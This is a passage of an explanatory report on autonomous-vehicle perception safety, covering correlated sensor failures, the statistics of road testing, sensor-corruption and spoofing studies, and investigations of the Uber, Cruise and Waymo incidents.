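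Neural networks show the same pattern. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Using separate training images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the network's architecture had little effect. Penalising shared errors during training could remove the correlation but made the individual networks less accurate. Viewing three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not to the level required for the testing argument.

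These were toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings don't transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Cao and colleagues compared camera and lidar detectors on real street scenes, which is closer to the case in question. Their totals for all distances imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the two detectors' misses. Distance explains part of this, since a far-off object is hard for any sensor to detect, but even within 10 m both detectors missed the same 5% of objects, where independence predicts about 3%. These were research detectors, so the 0.4 is a reason to doubt the independence assumption, but it isn't an estimate for any car on the road.

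Deliberately using different methods can help. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's model as one in which each team is free to choose its methods. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended it to teams that have to use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods and can be negative. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied similar reasoning to hardware in changing environments and found that forced diversity could in theory give better reliability than independent failures would.

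Suppose half of all driving is in rain, and a camera channel fails 1.8 times per 10,000 hours in rain and 0.2 times per 10,000 hours in dry weather, for an average of 1. If the other channel has the same failure rates, both fail at the same time 1.64 times per 100 million hours. If the other channel has these rates reversed, so that it fails mostly in dry weather, the figure drops to 0.36. This is the best theoretical argument for mixing kinds of sensor instead of fitting more cameras. It applies only to causes that affect the sensors differently, and a distant, half-hidden pedestrian is difficult for all of them to detect.

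### Braking on one report or on two

The p² result also assumes a particular rule for disagreements. Suppose one channel misses 1% of obstacles, the other misses 2%, and the misses are independent. A car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle misses only the obstacles that both miss, which is 1% × 2%, or 0.02%. A car that waits for both channels to agree misses every obstacle that either one misses:

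1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

That is worse than relying on the poorer channel alone.

The second car has far fewer false alarms. If each channel independently reports a nonexistent obstacle in 0.1% of clear scenes, the first car, which brakes when either channel reports one, brakes unnecessarily in about 0.2% of those scenes. The second, which brakes only when both do, brakes unnecessarily in 0.0001%. Molloy and McDermid's warning about rear-end collisions seems more realistic than Weast's view that false alarms are mainly a matter of comfort. Weast reasons that a following driver who keeps a safe distance will not hit the car, but acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that plenty of drivers follow too closely. However, a developer who reduces false alarms by requiring both channels to agree loses the squared miss rate that justified adding the second channel.

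With three channels, a car can brake when at least two detect an obstacle. If each channel misses 1% of obstacles and raises false alarms in 0.1% of clear scenes, the car misses about 0.03% of obstacles and brakes falsely in about 0.0003% of clear scenes, so both error rates are lower than with a single channel. Gottschalk and colleagues adjust the balance between misses and false alarms with rules of this kind, which require k out of n channels to work.

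All these figures change if the errors are dependent. In the two-channel example, if the weaker channel misses every obstacle that the stronger one misses, a system that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle misses 1% of obstacles, 50 times the figure under independence. A system that brakes only when both channels report an obstacle misses 2%.

### How many miles would prove it

A developer could avoid assumptions about independence by driving the complete system and counting failures. Let r be the true failure rate per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is:

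(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and so:

r ≤ 3/n, with 95% confidence

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's in late 2025, would need five months at the same pace.

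Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles needed for stronger claims and for less severe events:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
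| Rate is 20% below human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of finishing without one. After one death, the test would have to run to about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles to come, so a record without deaths on dry suburban streets is weak evidence of safety in snow. Kalra and Paddock add that the human benchmark changes over time, since the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety and that developers need other kinds of evidence as well. This still looks right for deaths. Injuries and crashes are common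 enough for a large fleet to measure, as later sections discuss.

Flight-control software has to meet a much stricter target than driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours, so a single copy would be expected to run for more than a million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Road testing can establish something about driverless cars because they have an easier target and far more copies in use.

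Butler and Finelli also showed that testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, so assuming it does not solve the problem. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate that a three-version system fails at a rate of about 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is hundreds of times too low. Knight and Leveson's experiment could reveal dependence because joint failures were frequent enough to observe.

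Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same result for driving. On their most favourable assumptions, directly proving that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than €1 trillion. Two independent channels would cut this to about 52 million images, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is small enough to ignore takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

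Redundancy can reduce the testing required for simple functions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows lower test targets for redundant channels if engineers verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistical model. It adds that a fully independent second channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

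### Software updates

The 3/n bound applies to a system that does not change. Suppose a developer drives 275 million miles without a death, updates the software and drives another 5 million, also without a death. Strictly, only the last 5 million miles describe the new version, so the upper bound is 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate.

Few people would believe the updated car was that dangerous, since most of its software is the same and the old miles are surely relevant. But the formula can't count those miles partially, and how much they should count depends on the change. Correcting one speed limit in a map should affect only that road, while retraining a perception network can alter its behaviour anywhere. Weast uses this problem to argue for separate channels, since a single channel would have to complete its 100-million-hour test without an update. Separate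 channels need shorter tests, which are easier to repeat, but a new version of one channel may fail at the same time as the other more often than the old version did.

Updates usually fix faults, so engineers use statistical models to project how the failure rate will fall as more bugs are removed, based on how it has fallen so far. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to six programs from an earlier experiment, with the same flight-control target. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

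### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian methods can give old evidence partial credit. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates based on earlier versions, simulation, track tests and engineering analysis, and then revise it as the car drives. With one convenient choice of prior (an exponential distribution), the earlier evidence counts as b failure-free miles, and the bound becomes:

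r ≤ 3/(b + n), with 95% probability

If engineers give the previous version's 275 million miles half credit, the new version needs about 137 million miles instead of 275 million. With no prior evidence, b is zero, the bound is 3/n again, and the method gives a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next n miles, however large n is. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that the system will go even longer without a failure.

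The road test can't show whether half credit was fair, because the failures needed to judge that are too rare to occur during the test. Different sources of prior evidence can also share an error. If neither the simulator nor the test track includes freezing fog, their agreement adds no information about how the system performs in it.

Driving after an update is much better at exposing faults that kill often than faults that kill rarely. Suppose engineers see a 1% chance that an update introduced a fault that kills somebody every 10 million miles. Ignoring deaths from other causes, 5 million miles without a death reduce that chance to about 0.6%, and 50 million reduce it to less than 0.01%. If the suspected fault would kill somebody every 100 million miles, enough to nearly double the human death rate, 50 million miles without a death reduce the chance only to about 0.6%. In *The Problems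 of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Bayesian methods raise those levels only as far as the earlier evidence warrants, and after a network is retrained, engineers have to judge how much weight to give that evidence largely without data.

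## Experiments with degraded, missing and attacked sensors

Fog, failed lidars and cameras knocked out of position occur too rarely in road tests to show how each affects a car's perception, and fog varies from one occurrence to the next. Researchers therefore alter the sensor data from a recorded drive by a set amount and measure how much worse the software performs. These experiments test fairly directly whether one sensor stays useful while another fails, which redundancy depends on.

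### How a corruption benchmark works

Most of the studies start from nuScenes or from KITTI, an older public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany. Both include labels for cars, pedestrians and other objects. A program alters the raw data before the detector receives them. It might whiten the images and thin out the lidar points to imitate fog, delete all but four of the lidar's 32 beams, blur the images, shift one sensor's data in space or time, or remove a sensor altogether. Each corruption has fixed severity levels, usually three or five. The detector's trained weights and the positions of the labelled objects stay the same, so any fall in the score comes from the corruption.

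The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. For one class, such as pedestrians, a program sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list, counting a box as correct if it matches a labelled pedestrian not already matched to another box. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled pedestrians found. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall, counting precision as zero at any level the detector never reaches.

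Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 when it finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and it never finds the last one:

average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes, usually multiplied by 100. The nuScenes dataset also has a broader detection score, half of which is mAP, while the other half reflects errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

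To compare detectors, researchers divide each detector's scores on corrupted data by its score on clean data and average the results. A detector that scores 70 on clean data and 35 in fog retains 50% of its score. However, the ratio also rises when the clean score falls. Thai and colleagues raised one detector's average ratio from 80.1% to 81.4% by repairing damaged features before fusion. Its average corrupted score rose by 0.46 points, but its clean score fell by 0.54, and that fall accounts for about half of the improvement in the ratio.

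Many of the methods for degrading sensor data come from two earlier benchmarks. The 2023 benchmark nuScenes-R concentrated on broken equipment, including lost lidar beams, a narrowed field of view and blocked cameras. MultiCorrupt, from 2024, covered ten kinds of degradation. According to Thai and colleagues, it showed that robustness depends strongly on how a detector combines its sensors. Later studies vary the methods, severities, trained weights and scoring programs. A score of 60 in one paper's fog test may therefore be no better than a 50 in another's, so scores can only be compared safely within a single study.

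### Missing sensors

The simplest test is to remove a sensor. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, did this to three detectors that merge camera and lidar features on a bird's-eye-view grid. BEVFusion is a widely used design that expects both sensors. UniBEV, an earlier alternative, aims to work with either one missing. SB-BEVFusion is the paper's own modification of BEVFusion. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on nuScenes.

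| Sensors supplying data | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 66.9 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| Lidar only | 56.4 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Camera only | 1.1 | 35.0 | 20.0 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, although all six cameras were working perfectly. In training, its later layers had only received camera features together with lidar features, and they had evidently learned to do little with camera features alone. The cameras' limits don't explain the failure, since UniBEV scored 35 points with the cameras alone.

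The modification mainly changes the training. Essl and colleagues trained the network on every scene three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar only and once with cameras only, in shuffled order. When both sensors are present, the software averages their two grids cell by cell. When one is missing, it passes the other grid directly to the same later layers. This recovered nearly all of the lidar-only performance and some of the camera-only performance. On undamaged data, mAP rose slightly and the broader detection score fell slightly, from 70.3 to 69.7. UniBEV remained much better with cameras alone. Essl and colleagues suspect this is because it refines the camera features before placing them on the grid.

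Older detectors depend on lidar just as heavily. Thai and colleagues collected nuScenes-R results from several papers for TransFusion, SparseFusion and UniTR, all of which combine cameras and lidar. Without lidar data, each scored 0.1 points or less. With camera views dropped, they scored between 59.7 and 61.6. Differences in method between the papers could hardly produce a gap of 60 points. In a car with one of these detectors, the cameras would provide no backup if the lidar failed.

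MoME, the detector with separate camera, lidar and joint decoders, did much better in Thai and colleagues' own runs, keeping 42.4 of its 71.2 points with no lidar. So the collapse to zero is avoidable, though a car that loses a third or more of its accuracy should probably look for somewhere to stop.

### Sensors that are present but wrong

Sensors degrade more often than they fail completely, and a degraded sensor is harder to notice than a dead one. Methods for handling missing data vary in how much they help with bad data.

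In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested software that draws a live map of lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries from camera and lidar data. They corrupted the nuScenes dataset in 13 ways, each at three severities. Two corruptions affect only the camera, two affect only the lidar, and four pair a camera fault with a lidar fault. The other five (fog, snow, motion blur, and misalignment in space or in time) involve both sensors. They tested two existing map builders, MapTR and HIMap, with and without a package of remedies. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy on clean data that each version retained.

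| Corruption | MapTR | MapTR with remedies | HIMap | HIMap with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera failure | 79 | 93 | 63 | 93 |
| Lidar crosstalk | 85 | 87 | 94 | 93 |
| Camera failure and crosstalk | 58 | 79 | 54 | 83 |
| Motion blur | 70 | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| Fog | 68 | 69 | 76 | 77 |
| Snow | 20 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Misalignment in space | 69 | 63 | 77 | 72 |
| Misalignment in time | 77 | 73 | 75 | 73 |
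| Average of all 13 | 70 | 79 | 68 | 82 |

Snow was by far the worst condition, presumably because it hides the markings from the cameras and also scatters the laser pulses. MapTR retained 79% of its accuracy after a camera failure and 85% under crosstalk, which is interference between lidars. Under both together it retained 58%, less than the 67% expected if the two effects simply multiplied. Testing one fault at a time would miss this extra loss.

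Hao and colleagues tested three remedies, separately and together. During training, they hid patches of the images and deleted random lidar points. They also randomly dropped all of one sensor's features. The third remedy was a fusion module that lets each sensor's grid adjust the other's before the two merge. Individually, the remedies gave little reliable improvement, and the fusion module alone lowered MapTR's average from 69.5% to 67.3%. Together they helped a good deal, mostly where the camera had failed, and also raised clean accuracy from 62.5 to 71.5 mAP for MapTR and from 74.3 to 77.0 for HIMap.

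With misaligned sensors, the retained share of clean accuracy fell. For MapTR, this is partly because its clean score rose so much that the share fell even though accuracy on misaligned data improved. HIMap's accuracy under spatial misalignment fell by nearly two points. Dropping sensors in training seems not to help with data that arrive on time and look normal but are shifted half a metre to the left. Used alone, sensor dropping cut MapTR's retained share under spatial misalignment from 69% to 57%.

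Essl and colleagues got a similar result for object detection. They ran their detectors through five families of corruption from MultiCorrupt: lost lidar beams, fog, motion blur, and misalignment in space and in time. Averaged over all of them, BEVFusion had a detection score of 52.7 and the modified version 53.2. The same modification had added about 19 points of mAP when the lidar was missing. (The paper gives its detector the best retained share, 76.8%, just ahead of UniBEV's 76.6%. The scores it lists work out at 76.3%, just behind.)

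Bad sensor data can be worse than none. MoME, a detector built specifically to survive sensor failures, scored 42.4 with no lidar at all but only 10.8 when Thai and colleagues fed it lidar data with moderate crosstalk. It has a camera-only decoder and would have scored far higher using it, so the component that assigns objects to decoders apparently did not classify the noisy lidar as faulty. Other detectors lost little accuracy in published crosstalk tests, which suggests that the weakness lies in MoME and not in sensor fusion generally.

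Thai and colleagues designed their repair method for these cases. They freeze an existing detector and insert small networks where camera and lidar features enter the fusion step. Each network computes a correction and adds it to the features. The corrections start at zero, so the detector's behavior is unchanged at first. Training on damaged examples then updates only the small networks.

On KITTI, with 20 corruptions at five severities, this repair raised one detector's average precision for cars from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow, from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. Accuracy on clean data did not fall. The average over all 20 corruptions rose less, from 73.7 to 77.0, because many of them had barely affected the detector. On nuScenes, repair improved MoME under 11 of 21 corruptions. Its score under crosstalk rose from 10.8 to 16.3, still far below its score with no lidar. When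 the lidar was missing entirely, repair did not help (42.1 with it, 42.4 without), because the corrections can only strengthen evidence that is still in the data.

Developers may like the idea because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds only about 3 to 6 milliseconds per frame. They would still have to do most of the testing, because the repair is in effect a software update. The small networks also learned from simulated damage, probably including some of the kinds Thai and colleagues then tested them on, so an unfamiliar kind of dirt on the lens would be a harder test.

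### Deliberate interference

Somebody may also interfere with a sensor on purpose. A low average failure rate is less reassuring against attacks than against accidental faults, because an attacker can wait for the moment when a failure would do the most harm.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, examined five designs that combine cameras with radar. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to each part of the scene. Zhou and colleagues altered nuScenes data from one sensor at a time, using eight alterations for the camera (three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and a lens distortion) and three for the radar (wrong distances, false points and missing points).

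The table shows scores under a strong perturbation of each sensor. Detection scores are mAP (higher is better), and depth scores are mean errors in metres (lower is better).

| Design | Camera clean → strongly blurred | Radar clean → distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | 36.3 → 27.2 | 38.0 → 36.5 |
| CRN (detection) | 47.3 → 35.4 | 57.5 → 53.0 |
| Cam&mmWave (depth) | 2.0 → 10.4 | 2.0 → 2.3 |
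| DORN (depth) | 2.4 → 10.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |

The clean scores in the camera and radar tests don't always match, so only changes within each column are meaningful. Both detectors clearly relied mainly on the camera. They lost about a quarter of their accuracy when the camera images were blurred, but only 4% and 8% when the radar distances were wildly wrong. Deleting 70% of the radar points reduced accuracy even less. Adding 10% false points slightly improved both scores, which suggests that the true points had been contributing little.

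Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the designs use radar. A camera image has information in every pixel, while radar provides only sparse points. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal and weight those by a learned confidence. A false radar point in an empty patch of road therefore usually never reaches the fusion step. The depth estimators use radar distances more directly, so tampering affected them somewhat more, though still much less than blur did.

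A detector that tolerates bad radar because it mostly ignores radar can't fall back on it when the camera fails. The results for CRN and RADIANT suggest that both have this problem. The researchers altered only the front camera of six. At full strength, most of the eight camera perturbations left both detectors at about three quarters of their clean score, and making the blur stronger hardly changed that. A loss that levels off at a quarter is roughly what one would expect if the front view had become useless, including its radar, while the other five views were unaffected.

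The paper's most alarming figure, a 251% rise in depth error from even the mildest vertical motion blur, comes from Cam&mmWave, the most affected design. For DORN the rise was about 104%. Nobody interfered with a physical camera or tuned the perturbations to fool a particular network, and a tailored attack could do more damage. Most of the perturbations look like the effects of a dirty lens or a shaking mount, so the study tests ordinary image corruption at least as much as it tests attacks.

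As a defence, Zhou and colleagues propose that the software continuously estimate each sensor's reliability and check whether the sensors agree, much as in the consistency test for the obstacle at 40 m or 50 m. If they disagree, the software could compare each sensor's reading with a prediction from earlier frames, gradually give more weight to the more plausible sensor, and rely on it alone if necessary. The proposal is sensible, but they did not build or test any part of it.

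Lidar can be deceived more directly by spoofing, in which a sensor accepts a false signal as real. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports experiments with real equipment in which outside interference made lidar show nonexistent obstacles or miss real ones. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the false data disrupted object detection and led to hazardous driving. The data also corrupted the grid of occupied cells, the usual safeguard against objects that the classifier can't identify. The paper finds that each defence it discusses has practical limits.

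Spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many vehicles work out their movement by matching each lidar scan to previous ones, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SLAM that succeeded much more often in cities than earlier attempts had. Cities had seemed fairly safe because buildings and street furniture give the software so much to match. The paper also offers a defence that uses the vehicle's inertial sensors, which rely on no outside signal. If the scans imply a movement that the inertial sensors did not measure, the software can treat the scans as unreliable. In the paper's tests, this defence detected the spoofing accurately and reduced the resulting error in position.

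The same comparison can help defend satellite positioning, whose signals are very faint at the ground. A jammed receiver reports that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one may report a precise position that is wrong, which is worse for a system that weights its sources by their stated precision. Receivers can look for signals that are implausibly strong or that all arrive from one direction, and some newer satellite signals carry a digital signature that proves their origin. A car can also check its position against wheel speeds, lidar and a stored map. A ship far from land has fewer landmarks to compare with, and its inertial sensors drift, so they become a weaker check the longer it depends on them.

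A successful spoof does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on driverless vehicles, traces each attack's effects from the sensor through detection and planning to the vehicle's behavior on the road. False lidar data that hide an object lead to a collision only if lidar dominates the sensor fusion, and the result also depends on how long the interference lasts and how close the object is. The outcome of an attack that only slows lidar processing depends on the scenario. Cameras and radar can keep an attack from causing a crash, but only if the car's software gives them enough weight. The missing-sensor tests suggest that many research detectors give them too little.

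### From detection scores to driving

Nearly all of these results come from recorded data, which doesn't change in response to what the system does. If a detector misses a cyclist in one frame, the next frame still shows the street from the original car's position. A real car that missed the cyclist would be closer by then, or steering towards her. Recorded data can also make a system look less safe than it is. A driverless car that slows down in fog gets more frames in which to find the cyclist and needs less room to stop, but the benchmark doesn't measure these benefits.

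Simulated fog also differs from real fog. A program can fade an image according to distance, but real fog comes in banks, wets the lens, spreads the glare of headlamps and changes how other people drive. A network trained on simulated fog may only learn patterns specific to the simulator. This matters most for methods of coping with degraded sensors, because their developers usually train and test them on similar kinds of artificial damage.

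Detection scores don't reflect how dangerous each error is. Mean average precision counts every labelled object of a class equally, so missing a pedestrian on the far pavement lowers the score as much as missing one in front of the bumper. Losing an object for one frame in ten also lowers the score, even if the tracker bridges the gap. Delay has no effect on the score. Pham and colleagues, whose tests slowed Apollo's lidar detection, also found that recordings contain few scenes busy enough to cause trouble. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in under 0.3% of nearly 300,000 lidar frames. A detector could therefore score well on nuScenes and still fall behind in a crowded scene, such as outside a football ground.

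Scoring the path that the software plans is one step closer to driving. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) does this for vision-language models, networks that take in both images and text. It adds fog, snow, rain, blur and changes of brightness to nuScenes at three severities, and compares the model's predicted path with the recorded one. This measures something the car would act on, but the car doesn't follow the path during the test, so small errors can't build up.

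In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the vehicle and so change what the sensors pick up next. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in the CARLA driving simulator for *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. Their simulated car drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 km while its camera, lidar or both were faulty. The faults included mud on the lens, glare, darkness, motion blur and a blocked wedge of the lidar's view.

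The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Under CARLA's usual rules, hitting a pedestrian halves this factor. Tao and colleagues compared three ways of fusing the sensors and ran each three times. The first gives the two sensors fixed equal weights. The second, an established design called TransFuser, learns which features to attend to but doesn't assess their quality. The third is their own method, VG-SAF.

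| Faulty sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

A system that drove on the same faulty camera with no lidar at all scored 18.4, so adding a healthy lidar with a fixed equal weight brought no visible benefit. (The difference of about 4 points is within the spread between runs, so it would be too much to conclude that the lidar did harm.)

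VG-SAF estimates reliability for each small area of each sensor's view, so that mud on one corner of the lens doesn't condemn the whole image. When the training program adds a fault, it also records which pixels it damaged and how badly. The network learns to report an uncertainty that grows with the damage, up to about 20 times the normal level for a destroyed pixel in most of its outputs. The fusion step then multiplies the features in each area by:

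weight = t × e^(−ηV)

V is the estimated uncertainty of that area, and η sets how sharply the weight falls as V rises. The factor t is the sensor's share of overall trust, which depends on how much of its view still looks reliable. This share can't go below 0.15, because even a badly degraded camera may be the only sensor that can read a traffic light.

These tests also show how perception errors become driving errors. In one simulated night run, TransFuser's camera network labelled a gravel shoulder as road, and the car ran off the road on a bend. VG-SAF gave the dark image less weight and finished the route. Tao and colleagues noticed that faults affecting a whole image or scan tended to push TransFuser off the road, while local ones such as mud or a blocked wedge of the scan led to collisions, a difference that wouldn't be visible from detection scores alone.

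VG-SAF's uncertainty barely responded to a shift in the camera's colours, reaching only 1.1 times the normal level. When both sensors were damaged equally, it gave the camera more weight as the damage increased, because its uncertainty estimates react more strongly to lidar damage than to camera damage. Its scores were also modest: even with only one faulty sensor, its average penalty factor was about 0.5, the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian on every route. An operator could not run a taxi with that performance, and the sensible response to most of these faults would be to stop the vehicle.

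Closed-loop evidence from outside this simulator is harder to find. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also goes beyond detection accuracy, recording whether a run was completed, how it failed and how far the vehicle strayed from its intended path. Tao and colleagues accept that real faults may differ from theirs in appearance and duration. In their tests a fault is present in every frame, so the car never has to cope with one that begins mid-run, such as a lens getting muddy halfway through a junction.

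## Investigations of accidents and repeated failures on the road

When a driverless car fails on a public road, investigators can compare its logs with video and the layout of the street, and often trace the error from the sensors to the wheels. In the United States, most of the published evidence comes from two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause, usually after a year or more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes manufacturers' recall reports, along with short notices of new investigations. A recall report can reveal a software fault that no outsider could have found, but the company writes the report about its own defect.

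### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting.

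The car had radar, lidar and a camera (KPBS, 2019). According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 mph, the car covered more than 100 m in that time, several times the distance it needed to stop.

The software kept switching its label for the woman between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the lane she was in, although she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

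The car also braked late for a separate reason. The software determined that a collision was imminent about 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding because the company was worried about false alarms. The system then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, far too late to make a difference. KQED reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was in control and was relying on the operator to step in.

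*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) concluded that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. This makes sense for a test car with a person aboard to catch the software's mistakes. For driverless cars, which have no such person, the more relevant findings are that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and that it was designed to wait one second before emergency braking. The software was experimental and is now more than eight years old, so the case is poor evidence of how well current cars recognise pedestrians.

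### Cruise's taxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then moved again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

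Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's findings. Up to the first collision, the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that first hit her. When the taxi then hit her itself, its software classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind that decision. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and misjudged its own position.

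Clearing the lane is a sensible response to a minor sideswipe. Here, the manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition caused a further injury because the software represented the collision incorrectly. A human driver who had just run somebody over would probably have kept the car still or got out to look.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath did at least as much damage to its business as the crash itself. At first, the company told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune. Luu's detailed notes on a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel record that Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had also dragged her. They had planned to disclose this by playing the full video. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise's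 later summary of the order, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recounts in an analysis of the crash that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company then cut 24% of its workforce.

Cruise commissioned both inquiries, which limits what outsiders can check. The public version of Exponent's report is redacted. Smith (2024), writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Quinn Emanuel also didn't interview the regulators, according to Luu's notes, and left the wider safety of Cruise's cars to people with engineering expertise.

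### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta and came upon a bus doing this. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the extended stop arm, while children were getting off on the right.

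A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one report at that point, but it considered earlier similar incidents highly likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Reuters reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car paused and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

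Waymo gave its explanation in a recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which NHTSA published. A feature in the cars kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It had apparently caused no trouble near school buses until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released new software that used a different method to predict what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would move off to clear the way.

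The cars could detect the bus and usually slowed or stopped for it, so this was a failure of decision-making. It also shows why it is hard to count test miles driven before an update as evidence that the updated system is safe. Waymo changed one component, the prediction software, and a feature it had not changed began causing the cars to break the law. Miles driven before August would not have revealed the problem.

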